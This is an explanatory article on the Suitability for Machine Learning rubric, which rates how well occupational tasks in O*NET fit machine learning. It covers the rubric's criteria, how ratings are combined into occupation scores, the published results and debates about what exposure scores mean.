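# Suitability for machine learning: rating what AI can do in each occupation, and revising the ratings as judgement and technology change

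## Tasks, occupations and the meaning of AI exposure

Suitability for machine learning (SML) is a score from 1 to 5 for how well a piece of work fits what machine learning can do. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task through experience, usually by finding patterns in data. Raters assign the score using a rubric, a fixed list of statements that they apply to one piece of work at a time. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published the rubric in 2017. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) applied a slightly extended version to 2,069 work activities and computed scores for nearly every occupation in the United States. Experts in machine learning shaped and checked the rubric, but crowd workers, who earn a small sum per task on an online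 platform, gave most of the ratings.

SML is one of several measures of occupational AI exposure, the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Researchers and policymakers use these measures when they want to know which workers a technology might affect but have little evidence yet of its effects.

### Work as a bundle of tasks

It is hard to say whether a computer can replace a bank teller, because a teller does many different things. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could perform. On this view, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and technology affects it task by task. Cash machines, for example, took over much of what tellers did, although they could not verify a signature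 or make polite conversation.

Their account of what computers can do begins with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. They argued that computers two centuries later still did the same kind of thing, but much faster, by executing stored instructions that fixed in advance what to do in each contingency. So they called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense, but driving through city traffic is not, even though most adults do it without much thought.

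A short production model shows why the distinction matters for workers:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour and C is computer capital, with labour and capital both in units of effective work. Computer capital and routine labour are added together inside the bracket, so one can replace the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket. When computing gets cheaper and firms buy more of it, the bracket grows, and an extra hour of nonroutine work produces more. Computers therefore compete with routine labour while making nonroutine labour more valuable. Perfect substitution inside the bracket is a simplification, and the argument holds as long as computers replace routine labour more easily than nonroutine labour.

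To test the model, Autor and his co-authors matched official job descriptions to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s, and the decline was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. They estimated that changes in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations. This makes it harder to score occupations, because the work can change a good deal while the title stays the same.

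The task view itself is also open to doubt. In *GPTs are GPTs*, a study of exposure to large language models, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a list of tasks may omit skills that competent workers use without naming them, and that some tasks depend on the completion of others. They conceded that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work, most of their exposure analysis would not hold. The same limitation applies to SML ratings.

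### Polanyi's paradox and supervised learning

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." Someone can study the theory of the motorcar thoroughly and still not be able to drive. Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox. It was a hard limit for conventional software, because a programmer cannot code rules that nobody can state, such as those for driving. Autor and colleagues gave the example of reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque.

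Supervised learning, the workhorse of machine learning in 2017, gets round the difficulty. Take the cheque. Nobody writes a rule for telling a 4 from a 9. Developers instead collect many images of handwritten digits and attach to each a label giving the correct digit. A program with a large number of adjustable values guesses the label for each image, and a training procedure changes the values so as to reduce the errors. Put formally, the developers have pairs of inputs and outputs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and training searches for a function f that makes the average error

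(1/n) × Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small. They then try f on images that played no part in the training. If it does well there, they have a usable mapping from inputs to outputs, though they may be unable to explain how it works. The clerk's unspoken knowledge gets in through the labels: a clerk has to know which digit is on the cheque, but does not have to know how he or she recognizes it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning would affect quite different tasks from earlier waves of automation. Older software needed rules that someone could write out, whereas supervised learning needed examples, with actions and results that could be measured well enough for a machine to learn the connection between them. Reading handwriting, for example, is hard to reduce to written rules but can be learned from examples. Researchers therefore needed new criteria, because even a good measure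 of how routine a job is would be a poor guide to which tasks machine learning would affect.

This change of view was fairly recent. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane mentioned neural networks, the layered functions behind most of the later progress, only in a footnote, as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. By 2014 Autor was treating machine learning as one of two ways to computerize tasks that call for judgement and common sense, as Wladawsky-Berger (2014) recounts. The other was environmental control, or engineering the surroundings so that a machine can work despite its limitations. Autor discussed Amazon's warehouse robots as an example. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Autor doubted that either approach would go as far as its admirers expected.

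Events have favoured those who were optimistic about machine learning. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) observe that AI, by following implicit rules learned from very large datasets, now automates cognitive work that economists used to class as nonroutine. They consider the old division between routine and nonroutine work insufficient for generative AI.

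### How O*NET describes a job

Scoring occupations by their tasks requires a list of the tasks, which most studies take from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each task in O*NET belongs to exactly one occupation, according to its *Task Statements* documentation. My Next Move, a careers site that draws on O*NET, has a *Radiologists* page, for example, that describes the occupation as diagnosing and treating diseases and injuries with medical imaging, then lists some of its tasks. Besides reading images, the fuller list of core tasks in *Radiologists* includes taking patients' histories, treating complications such as oversedation or bleeding, setting safety standards and conferring with other clinicians.

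Detailed work activities (called "direct work activities" in the 2018 paper) are shorter and more general than task statements, and many occupations can share them. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* returns "Gather medical information from patient histories" as one of the activities for radiologists. This describes much the same work as the history-taking task, but omits the task statement's references to electronic records, dictated reports and calls to referring doctors.

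| Level | What it is | Example for radiologists | Number in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | A job title with an official description | Radiologists | 964 |
| Task | A duty specific to one occupation | Prepare comprehensive interpretive reports of findings | 18,156 |
| Detailed work activity | A general description that occupations share | Communicate test or assessment results to medical professionals | 2,069 |

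In O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file, each detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to one general activity. The links between detailed activities and tasks matter more for exposure scores, because a researcher who has rated an activity can apply that rating to every task that involves it. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file contains 24,087 of these links, or roughly a dozen for each activity.

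Rating every activity once on the extended rubric's 23 statements takes about 48,000 judgements, while rating every task would take about 418,000. A careful study needs several raters for each item, which multiplies both totals. Rating activities also ensures that the same activity gets the same score wherever it occurs.

A single rating for an activity does not always suit every occupation that shares it. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which O*NET attaches both to gambling cage workers, who cash cheques for patrons in person, and to online merchants, who e-mail customers to confirm orders. Both occupations get the same rating for the activity, and the raters in that study mostly did not know which occupations an activity came from. Some tasks, such as a kindergarten teacher's task of involving parent volunteers in children's play,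 have no detailed activity attached, so ratings of activities alone do not cover them.

*O*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) describes a project to make the activities more useful for career exploration and human resources work. Nobody designed them with AI in mind. They also change between releases: O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) page records that analysts updated the detailed activities of 205 occupations in the August 2026 release. Two studies that rely on O*NET may therefore be based on slightly different lists of activities.

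### What an exposure score leaves open

AI exposure describes what the technology could do and is not a forecast. SML concerns technical feasibility, meaning whether machine learning could do the work, regardless of cost, law, custom or anyone's willingness to use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this explicitly and add that they considered relatively near-term opportunities. Eloundou and her co-authors count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. They deliberately do not distinguish between helping the worker and replacing the worker. Because the two studies measure related but different quantities, a high score in one does not imply a high score in the other.

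Suppose that software can draft a radiologist's report just as well in less than half the usual time. The task is then exposed in Eloundou's sense, even if no radiologist's work has changed yet. Whether a hospital adopts the software depends on its price, on liability and on what regulators allow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that economic models of tasks assume a firm gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper. Exposure scores don't include wages or prices, so they can't show which is cheaper.

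If the hospital adopts the software, it may let the program draft reports on its own, which is substitution, or have radiologists use it to work faster. Even if the program drafted every report, the rest of the radiologists' job would remain, and employment would then depend partly on whether cheaper reports led doctors to order more scans. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Autor wrote that tasks computers cannot take over generally gain from computerization, a fact he called "as fundamental as it is overlooked".

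The reviewers' most serious objection, to my reading of the evidence aside, concerns the list of tasks itself.

Exposure scores are based on how people work now, but important technologies tend to change how people work. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors note that radiologists have moved from reading film towards planning interventions, and bank tellers from handling cash towards customer service. When a reorganized job no longer includes a task, a high score on that task is of little use for understanding the person who used to do it. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock partly anticipated this objection by presenting SML mainly as a guide to redesigning jobs, but their scores are still based on the tasks that made up each job before any redesign.

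Researchers have not agreed on what a high score means for a worker. It might mean that the occupation will shrink, that its content will change, or that the worker will need retraining for the same job or a different one. The defensible reading is only that the technology could apply to a good deal of the occupation's work.

### Why somebody has to judge

Nobody can find out what AI can do in each occupation by testing it on every task, because there are some 18,000 tasks. Some would also be hard to score. A researcher could compare machine-drafted radiology reports with specialists' reports, given enough scans and enough specialists to mark the results. It is much less clear how to grade a system on conferring with colleagues about a diagnosis or enforcing safety standards. A better system might also arrive before the testing was finished.

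Exposure concerns what someone could build, so testing existing products would only partly measure it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it "daunting" to imagine every way of automating a task, since this would have meant competing with the ingenuity of all the world's entrepreneurs. They considered only machine learning as it then existed because its scope was easier to define.

Some researchers have tried to do without raters by comparing the wording of patents with that of tasks. One method, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, looks for matching pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease". This avoids the biases of expert opinion, but the method can miss context, and a shared phrase is weak evidence that an invention can do the task. Researchers also still have to judge which patents count as AI.

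Most studies therefore ask people, but it is hard to find people who know both the technology and the jobs. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had machine-learning experts label whole occupations as automatable or not, but such experts may know little about the jobs, while workers may misjudge the technology. Eloundou and her co-authors used annotators who were familiar with language models, and acknowledged that these annotators could be wrong about occupations they did not know. The 2018 study put experts' knowledge of the technology into the rubric, and crowd workers then recorded how strongly they agreed with each of its statements about each activity. This made it affordable to score almost the whole economy, but the scores depended heavily on how the statements were worded.

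## What the rubric asks and why

The wording of the statements goes back to *What can machine learning do?*, a short article in *Science* by Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017). It lists eight criteria for telling suitable tasks from unsuitable ones, and its supplement contains a longer rubric of 21 statements. The article gives reasons for the criteria, but raters later worked from the statements. According to MIT Better World's *Reinventing Jobs*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell began by working with a team of machine-learning experts. In the article, they also thank Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent machine-learning researchers, for discussions and comments.

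### The eight criteria

Most of the eight criteria describe work for which someone could specify the task precisely, measure performance and provide suitable examples, all of which supervised learning needs.

The list begins with tasks that involve *learning a function from well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs*, such as labelling medical records by the likelihood of cancer or predicting from a loan application whether the borrower will default. Supervised learning is of little use for tasks that nobody can put in this form. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell warn that the function captures a statistical correlation, which may not be causal. A bank could use it to predict defaults without learning whether a smaller loan would have prevented them.

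Next, *large digital data sets of input-output pairs* must exist or be possible to create. More examples make the function more accurate, and in many domains the performance of deep neural networks did not seem to level off as examples were added. A firm can create data by monitoring its own processes, paying people to label records or simulating the problem. The data must include the inputs that matter, because a system will miss any pattern that involves a variable it cannot observe.

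The task should also provide *clear feedback, with definable goals and metrics*. Developers have to state the goal but not the method. The quality of the feedback limits the quality of the result. A system that learns from dermatologists' diagnoses may copy their mistakes, whereas one that learns from biopsy results can become more accurate than the dermatologists. This kind of ground truth is hard to obtain in psychiatric diagnosis, hiring and legal cases.

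The fourth criterion excludes tasks that need *long chains of reasoning that depend on diverse background knowledge or common sense*, a limit that has moved a long way since 2017. Systems of the time were good at finding associations in their data but lacked knowledge from outside it. Andrew Ng had offered a rule of thumb, quoted in *When to Use Machine Learning* (Kayhan, 2022), that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, machine learning can probably automate it now or soon. Machine learning can also play Go and chess well, although both reward planning many moves ahead. A computer can simulate these games quickly and perfectly, unlike most real work, and so generate millions of labelled examples for itself.

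A suitable task has *no need for a detailed explanation* of how the system reached its decision. Large neural networks of the period had up to hundreds of millions of numerical weights, and their intermediate steps often did not match any concept a person would use. According to the article, though, people are no better at explaining some of what they do, such as recognizing a word from its sound.

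The rubric includes *tolerance for error* because training reduces errors but rarely eliminates them. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, error rates had fallen from more than 30 percent in 2010 to less than 3 percent, compared with roughly 5 percent for people. A model with a 3 percent error rate still mislabels about one photograph in 33.

*The function should not change rapidly over time*, because a trained system works well only on cases that resemble its training examples. When the cases change, developers have to retrain it. How fast the task changes matters relative to how fast new data arrive. Spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new e-mail arrives faster than spammers change their methods.

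The last criterion, *no specialized dexterity, physical skills or mobility*, does not follow from supervised learning. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attribute the clumsiness of robots mainly to the state of mechanical manipulators.

These criteria divide work in some unexpected ways. A system could help lawyers classify documents for a case but would do poorly at interviewing witnesses. Some sales work is well suited to machine learning because transcripts of online chats show which answers to common questions tend to lead to a sale. Some design work is suitable too. Software had produced a heat exchanger that met its requirements for weight, strength and cooling better than any human design. This was possible because engineers could specify the requirements and a simulator could test each candidate.

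### From criteria to statements

*The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023) reprints the 21 statements. Raters answer each on a scale from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree", and agreement always counts towards suitability. Statements about obstacles are therefore worded negatively, as in "Task does not require complex, abstract reasoning". Six of the 21 take this form. A rater who thinks a task does require such reasoning has to disagree with a negative statement, which is easy to get wrong. Survey designers often include some items where agreement lowers the score, to catch people who agree with everything. This rubric has none, so such a person would produce high scores.

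Four statements concern a task's inputs and outputs: people can specify both in machine-readable form; the task does not have a wide range of complex mental or physical outputs; it mainly involves matching information to concepts, labels, predictions or actions; and someone could convert it into answering multiple-choice questions, ranking options, predicting a number or grouping similar objects. The last statement is close to a list of what standard algorithms do. Kayhan, who teaches students to propose machine-learning projects, nevertheless finds that the 21 items give little insight into the nature of the inputs and outputs. Kayhan would also check whether the output becomes known only later, as with a patient's readmission to hospital, or is costly, laborious or subjective to produce. These checks help to show whether a model would be worth building, since it may not be even when a task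 gets top marks on all four statements.

Two more deal with data and feedback: a computer records, or could record, the task's information, and feedback on success is immediate. "Immediate" is stricter than the "clear" feedback in the eight criteria. The article gives predicting loan default as an example of a suitable task, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. That delay matters little to a developer who has old loan records to train on, but much more if the system has to learn by trial and error on the job.

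Three of the rubric's statements are about reasoning and planning. They are that the task needs no complex, abstract reasoning, that it needs no long-term planning, and that many of its components take a second or less. The last is a version of Ng's rule.

The four statements on routine and rules are harder to justify. Raters judge whether the task is highly routine and frequently repeated, whether rules can describe it, whether its instances resemble one another and its actions are measurable, and whether its actions follow a very specific order and practice is easy. Repetition does produce plenty of comparable examples, but ordinary software could already handle a task that rules can describe. Kayhan gives the example of a stock system that reorders a product whenever ten or fewer remain. A model trained on that system's records would only learn the same rule. Agreement that rules can describe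 a task may mean that it is easy to automate, but is poor evidence that it needs machine learning.

The rubric has two statements about human contact: the task needs no detailed, wide-ranging conversation, and it is not important for the output to seem to come from a human. It has one statement each on error tolerance and the need for explanation. The explanation statement covers only decisions "during task execution", so a rater could reasonably disregard the possibility that a customer will demand reasons a week later.

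The remaining four record whether the task uses text, images or video, speech, or other data. For the first three, it is enough that the task *might* use such data in the future, so probably all office work qualifies for text.

Two of the eight criteria are almost absent from this list. No statement says directly that the task stays stable over time, and physical work appears only in the phrase about complex outputs. The 2018 study used 23 statements, and Gizmodo's *The 8 Signs That Machine Learning Will Automate Some or All* reports that the researchers had added two items but does not name them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do say they considered extensive physical activity a challenge for machine learning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* project planned a separate rubric for robots.

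### Rating one activity

In *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, Brynjolfsson (2020) showed a workshop work activities that included "Respond to customer problems or complaints." The ratings below are invented to show how a careful person might apply the 21 statements to this activity.

| Statement, shortened | Invented rating | Where the rater hesitates |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are machine-readable | 3 | A refund is easy to specify, a satisfying apology is not |
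| A computer records the information, or could | 5 | Little doubt, since firms can store calls and messages |
| No wide range of complex outputs | 3 | Remedies are few, but explanations vary |
| Feedback is immediate | 3 | Anger shows at once, a lost customer months later |
| Output tolerates errors | 3 | A mistaken refund is cheap, a missed safety warning is not |
| Output need not seem to come from a human | 2 | Some customers want money, others want someone to listen |
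| No complex, abstract reasoning | 4 | Contract disputes are an exception |
| Mainly matching information to labels or actions | 4 | True of sorting complaints, less so of settling them |
| No detailed, wide-ranging conversation | 1 | Short complaints by web form might deserve a 3 |
| Highly routine and frequent | 4 | Certainly frequent, not always routine |
| Rules can describe it | 3 | Company policy covers refunds but not tact |
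| No need to explain decisions | 2 | A customer who gets no refund will ask why |
| Convertible to choosing, ranking, predicting or grouping | 4 | Works if the firm has standard remedies |
| No long-term planning | 5 | Little doubt for a single complaint |
| Uses text | 5 | None |
| Uses images or video | 3 | Photographs of damaged goods, perhaps |
| Uses speech | 5 | None, if the firm takes calls |
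| Uses other data | 4 | Order and payment records probably count |
| Many components take a second or less | 2 | Recognizing the topic does, calming someone down does not |
| Instances are similar and actions measurable | 3 | Call length is measurable, goodwill is less so |
| Specific order, and practice is easy | 3 | The order is loose but practice is easy |

The ratings add up to 71, an average of 3.38. That is close to the mean of 3.47 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for all activities, though their mean is based on 23 statements.

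Much of the hesitation comes from not knowing which complaint to picture. The description fits both a duplicate charge on a phone bill and a ruined wedding reception, which would get different ratings for error, conversation and the wish for a human. The three rows that join two claims are also hard to rate, because the rater may agree with only one of them. This happens in the last row, so the 3 is a compromise that doesn't reflect the rater's opinion of either claim.

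The scale adds to the uncertainty because a 3 can mean that the activity is middling, that it varies from case to case, or that the rater does not know. A more recent rubric, in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), avoids some of this ambiguity by describing the ends of its ten-point scales. On the feedback scale, 1 means that feedback is rare, delayed and holistic, and 10 means that it is continuous and immediate, with a diagnosis at every step.

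Small differences of judgement add up. If a second, equally careful rater scored seven of these statements one point higher, the average would rise by 0.33. For comparison, the activity scores in the 2018 study had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.32. The wording leaves plenty of room for raters to disagree, though how much the ratings depend on the rater is a separate problem.

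### What equal weights do

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe SML as a function of 23 equally weighted factors. For one set of ratings r₁ to r₂₃, the score is

SML = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₃) / 23

Moving one rating from 5 to 1 therefore lowers the score by 4/23, or 0.17. An activity loses only that much if its errors are intolerable instead of harmless and its other ratings stay the same. An activity that goes from full agreement to full disagreement on the four statements about routine and rules loses 0.70, more than two standard deviations of the activity scores. The weight of each subject depends on how many statements the rubric has about it, and nobody argued that routine should count four times as much as error.

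Septiandri and colleagues noticed that SML placed managers among the occupations that machine learning would affect least and concierges among those it would affect most, although both jobs involve a lot of contact with people. They point out that only one item covers interpersonal interaction, so it can contribute little to the total, and that the item refers to a wide range of interactions, which makes nuances hard to capture.

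Equal weights are transparent, and in 2017 there was no large record of tasks that machine learning had taken over from which to estimate better weights. Asking about the same idea several times also averages out careless answers. But averaging within each group of statements before averaging across the groups can keep that benefit without giving the idea extra influence. For the complaints example, doing this and leaving out the four data-type statements lowers the score from 3.38 to 2.99, a drop of more than a standard deviation, even though no rating has changed.

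The data-type statements are the weakest part of the design, because they establish what kind of data a task uses, not whether a machine could do it. Suppose one activity uses only text, another uses all four types, and raters answer with only ones and fives. The second activity averages 0.52 higher over the 23 statements just because its data are more varied. If anything, a task that combined speech, images and text would have been harder for the specialized systems of 2017. It makes some sense to check that a task involves data machine learning can use, since systems had recently become good at images, speech and language. But one suitable type is enough for that, and averaging raises the score for each additional type.

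Other statements measure acceptance rather than capability. A family might object to receiving a letter of condolence written by software, even a good one. The statement about seeming human lowers the score for that objection, though the software's ability is the same. The need for explanation is often a legal or professional requirement, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell describe error tolerance as a criterion "constraining adoption". The rubric mostly concerns technical feasibility, but a few of its statements also reflect law and custom, so the later claim by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that it concerns only technical feasibility is not quite right.

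The mixture matters when researchers compare SML with other measures. Steele and Cruz observe that SML rates high-stakes tasks as less suitable, unlike more recent models. A program may read a scan equally well whether or not the patient's life depends on it. A low SML score could reflect the stakes, the program's limits or both, and the average does not show which.

### Averages, minimums and yes-or-no rules

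An average also lets high scores offset an obstacle that rules the task out. A hypothetical activity that scores 5 on twenty statements but 1 on error tolerance, because a single mistake would kill someone, averages 4.81. Another that scores 4 on every statement averages 4.00 and ranks well below it, even though it has no serious obstacle.

Taking the lowest rating as the score would reverse that order, giving the first activity a 1 and the second a 4. This would suit cases where every requirement is essential. Economists make a similar assumption in Leontief production, where the scarcest input limits output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use that assumption to discuss how the tasks within a job fit together, but their published scores allow a surplus of one quality to make up for a shortage of another within a single activity.

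A minimum has faults too. One careless answer can give an activity a low score. Using the minimum across all 21 statements would also be absurd, since a task that uses text but never speech would score 1 for that reason alone. The complaints example would score 1 because it requires conversation, which seems too harsh given that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought chatbots could handle common customer queries.

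Yes-or-no combinations are more flexible. A researcher might call an activity suitable if a computer can record its information, *and* it uses at least one of the four data types, *and* *either* its output tolerates errors or its feedback is immediate enough to catch them. Requiring "at least one" avoids penalising an activity for using only one type of data, and the "either" lets immediate feedback make up for low error tolerance. But these combinations need a cut-off. The complaints example has a 3 for both error tolerance and feedback, so it passes if a 3 counts as agreement and fails if agreement starts at 4. Someone also has to defend each "and" and "or", whereas an average looks neutral but isn't.

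Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried "more complex boolean combinations", or rules of this yes-or-no kind, in a companion paper, but the scores in the 2018 article are based on averages. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* addresses the problem by having the rater name a task's binding constraint, the dimension likely to score lowest, before scoring the task. This at least makes the rater look for an obstacle before high scores on other dimensions can hide it.

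The difficulty is smaller for someone who never computes the average. In MIT Sloan's *Machine learning will redesign, not replace, work*, Brynjolfsson said that any manager thinking of applying machine learning to a task could take some guidance from the rubric. A manager who uses it as a checklist and sees a 1 for error tolerance can keep a person checking the output, without needing to know how the other statements would affect the average.

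Brynjolfsson and Mitchell tied their criteria to the "currently dominant" kind of machine learning, and the 2018 article warned that the rubric would need updating as the technology advanced. Most of the statements, however, describe the work itself. For example, whether drawing up a legal strategy requires abstract reasoning does not depend on what machines can do. The scoring counts abstract reasoning against a task because of an assumption about the technology, so it can go out of date while the rater's answer remains correct.

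## From single ratings to an occupation's score

The 2018 study converted crowd workers' ratings of 2,069 activities into a single score for each of roughly 960 occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the basis of these scores briefly, as "averages of median ratings of activities". Later users of the data have described more of the steps.

### The calculation

Several crowd workers rated each activity on all 23 statements. An online catalogue of datasets, which is still under review, lists about seven responses per activity for the data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Brynjolfsson's 2020 slides give ten, but for a slightly different list of 2,059 activities, so the two figures probably refer to different rounds of rating. According to the catalogue, the researchers also removed responses with zero variance, in which a person gave the same answer to every statement. This filter would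 miss someone who alternated between 4 and 5 without reading.

The next step is to take the median, or middle answer, for each statement s about each activity a:

m(a, s) = median of the raters' answers

If seven raters answer 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the median is 4. The usual reason for preferring a median to a mean is that a single careless answer has little effect on it. But the median can change sharply when raters are split between high and low ratings. Four 1s and three 5s have a median of 1. If one rater switches from 1 to 5, the median becomes 5, whereas the mean only rises from 2.7 to 3.3.

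The activity's score, SML(a), is then the plain mean of its 23 medians.

It is unclear whether the 2018 scores count all four ratings on data types or only the highest. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe (2019) explain in *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market?* that only the highest counts towards the overall score. This rule would remove the bonus for using several types of data, and would lower the score in the customer complaints example from 3.38 to 3.28. However, the 2018 article does not mention such a rule, and Steele and Cruz describe all 23 factors as equally weighted.

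The remaining steps appear in the Institute for Work & Health's *Machine learning and the labour market* (2024), which applied the scores to Canadian jobs. A task receives the plain average of the scores of the activities linked to it:

SML(t) = average of SML(a) over the activities linked to task t

An occupation receives a weighted average of its tasks, in which more important tasks count for more:

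SML(o) = Σ w(t) × SML(t), where w(t) = importance of task t / total importance of all tasks in occupation o

The importance figures come from O*NET, which asks people to rate each task on a five-point scale and averages their answers.

Suppose a radiologist had only three tasks. The tasks in the table are shortened versions of real O*NET tasks, but the numbers are invented. Interpreting images has two linked activities, which score 3.7 and 4.1, so the task scores their average, 3.9. The other two tasks have one activity each.

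| Task | SML | Importance | Weight | Weight × SML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret images | 3.9 | 4.8 | 0.400 | 1.560 |
| Perform image-guided biopsies and similar procedures | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.367 | 1.137 |
| Advise on radiology equipment | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.233 | 0.793 |
| Total | | 12.0 | 1.000 | 3.490 |

The occupation scores 3.49, or 3.47 if the tasks count equally. Both scores are close to the average for all occupations, even though one of the three tasks would rank in the top quarter of all tasks and another in the bottom quarter.

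### The published scores

Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize the scores at each level:

| | Activities | Tasks | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Minimum | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.78 |
| 25th percentile | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.40 |
| 75th percentile | 3.70 | 3.68 | 3.50 |
| Maximum | 4.48 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Count | 2,069 | 19,612 | 966 |

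The text of the same article has different counts, 964 occupations and 18,156 tasks, without explanation. The means could easily have differed, because an activity that fifty tasks share counts fifty times in the average over tasks but once in the average over activities. That they are equal implies that widely shared activities are about as suitable for machine learning as rare ones.

Concierges and mechanical drafters have the highest scores, at 3.90, followed by morticians, undertakers and funeral directors at 3.89 and by credit authorizers and brokerage clerks at 3.78. Massage therapists have the lowest score, at 2.78. The next lowest are animal scientists (3.09), archeologists (3.11), public address announcers (3.13) and plasterers (3.14). Economists score 3.46.

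On the rubric's scale, 3 means "neither agree nor disagree", so massage therapists score slightly below neutral and concierges just short of "agree". Scores for occupations across the entire US economy span only 1.12 points of the scale's four-point range.

The scores are only weakly related to pay. Their correlation with an occupation's wage percentile is −0.14, so pay accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in scores. Their correlation with the wage-bill percentile (the wage bill is the wage multiplied by the number of workers) is 0.10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this as a sign that machine learning may affect a different part of the labour force from earlier automation, which had increased inequality by taking over routine clerical work. They added that firms might not follow the ranking, since managers have most to gain from automating suitable tasks on which they spend a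 lot in wages. The correlation may also be weak because the scores are noisy. However, in an essay that draws on a later round of ratings, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe report a clear tendency for lower-paid occupations to score higher.

### Why occupations end up close together

The standard deviation of the scores hardly changes from activities to tasks, because most tasks have only one or two linked activities to average. It falls by almost two thirds from tasks to occupations.

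Averaging does this to any set of numbers. If an occupation consisted of n tasks drawn at random, each with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of its average would be

σ / √n

Septiandri and colleagues found that occupations in O*NET have between 4 and 286 tasks, with a median of 20. For 20 tasks, the formula gives 0.31 / √20, or about 0.07. High and low scores within each occupation mostly cancel out, so the average is near 3.47 whatever the occupation.

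The actual standard deviation between occupations is 0.11, so tasks in the same occupation do resemble one another, but only weakly. Grouping tasks at random in sets of 20 would produce about 40 percent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between occupations, or 0.0048 out of 0.0121. Differences that arise this way are not errors, because the occupations do contain those tasks, but they mean that one can infer less from a score about the kind of job than one might expect.

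Because the scores are so compressed, small changes in them can greatly alter an occupation's rank. Half of all occupations, about 480, score between 3.40 and 3.50. Within that range, a rise of a hundredth of a point moves an occupation past nearly 50 others. An occupation could move from the 25th percentile to the 75th if raters had answered two or three of the 23 statements one point higher for each of its activities. A statement such as "economists are more exposed than 45 percent of occupations" would therefore be close to meaningless, although it is reasonable to conclude that a brokerage clerk's work suits machine learning better than a plasterer's.

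Researchers who need groups of exposed and unexposed workers usually divide the ranking at chosen cut-offs. The Institute for Work & Health classed the top tenth of Canadian occupations as highly exposed and the bottom tenth as having low exposure. The cut-offs were 3.597 and 3.351, about a quarter of a point apart. By this measure, 1.9 million Canadians, or 12 percent of the workforce, had highly exposed jobs and about 744,000 had jobs with low exposure. Using only the two ends sensibly avoids the crowded middle, but an occupation just inside either group differs very little from one just outside it.

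The institute also describes highly exposed occupations as those with the greatest proportion of suitable tasks, but a mean score can't show that proportion. An occupation in which every task scores 3.6 has the same mean as one in which half the tasks score 4.2 and half score 3.0, yet only the second has an obvious set of tasks to hand over to a machine.

### Mixed jobs and the case for redesign

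Brynjolfsson and colleagues based their main argument on this kind of mixture. They proposed a second measure, sdSML, the standard deviation of the task scores within an occupation. They argued that a firm has more to gain from reorganizing a job when its sdSML is high.

Their reasoning treats tasks as inputs in Leontief production, so the scarcest task limits output. Ten radiologists might each spend half their time reading images and half performing procedures. If software can read the images cheaply, every hour they spend reading is an hour they could have spent on procedures. As long as the job description ties the two tasks together, the hospital cannot get the full benefit of the software. If the hospital separates the tasks and leaves radiologists only the procedures, the same ten people can do twice as many, or five people can do the original number.

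Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe expected firms to redesign jobs more often than fully automate them, because machine learning can do some but not all of the work in most jobs. They reasoned that a firm would automate a job that machine learning could do entirely, leaving nothing to reorganize, and would have no reason to change a job in which machine learning could do nothing.

Machine learning is best at tasks with clear measures of success, so redesigning jobs around it would leave people with the tasks on which their performance is hardest to judge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that performance-linked pay would then become riskier for workers, and that firms might have to compensate them for the extra risk. They found that sdSML was only slightly higher in better-paid occupations, with a correlation of 0.17 with the wage percentile and practically none (0.002) with the wage-bill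 percentile.

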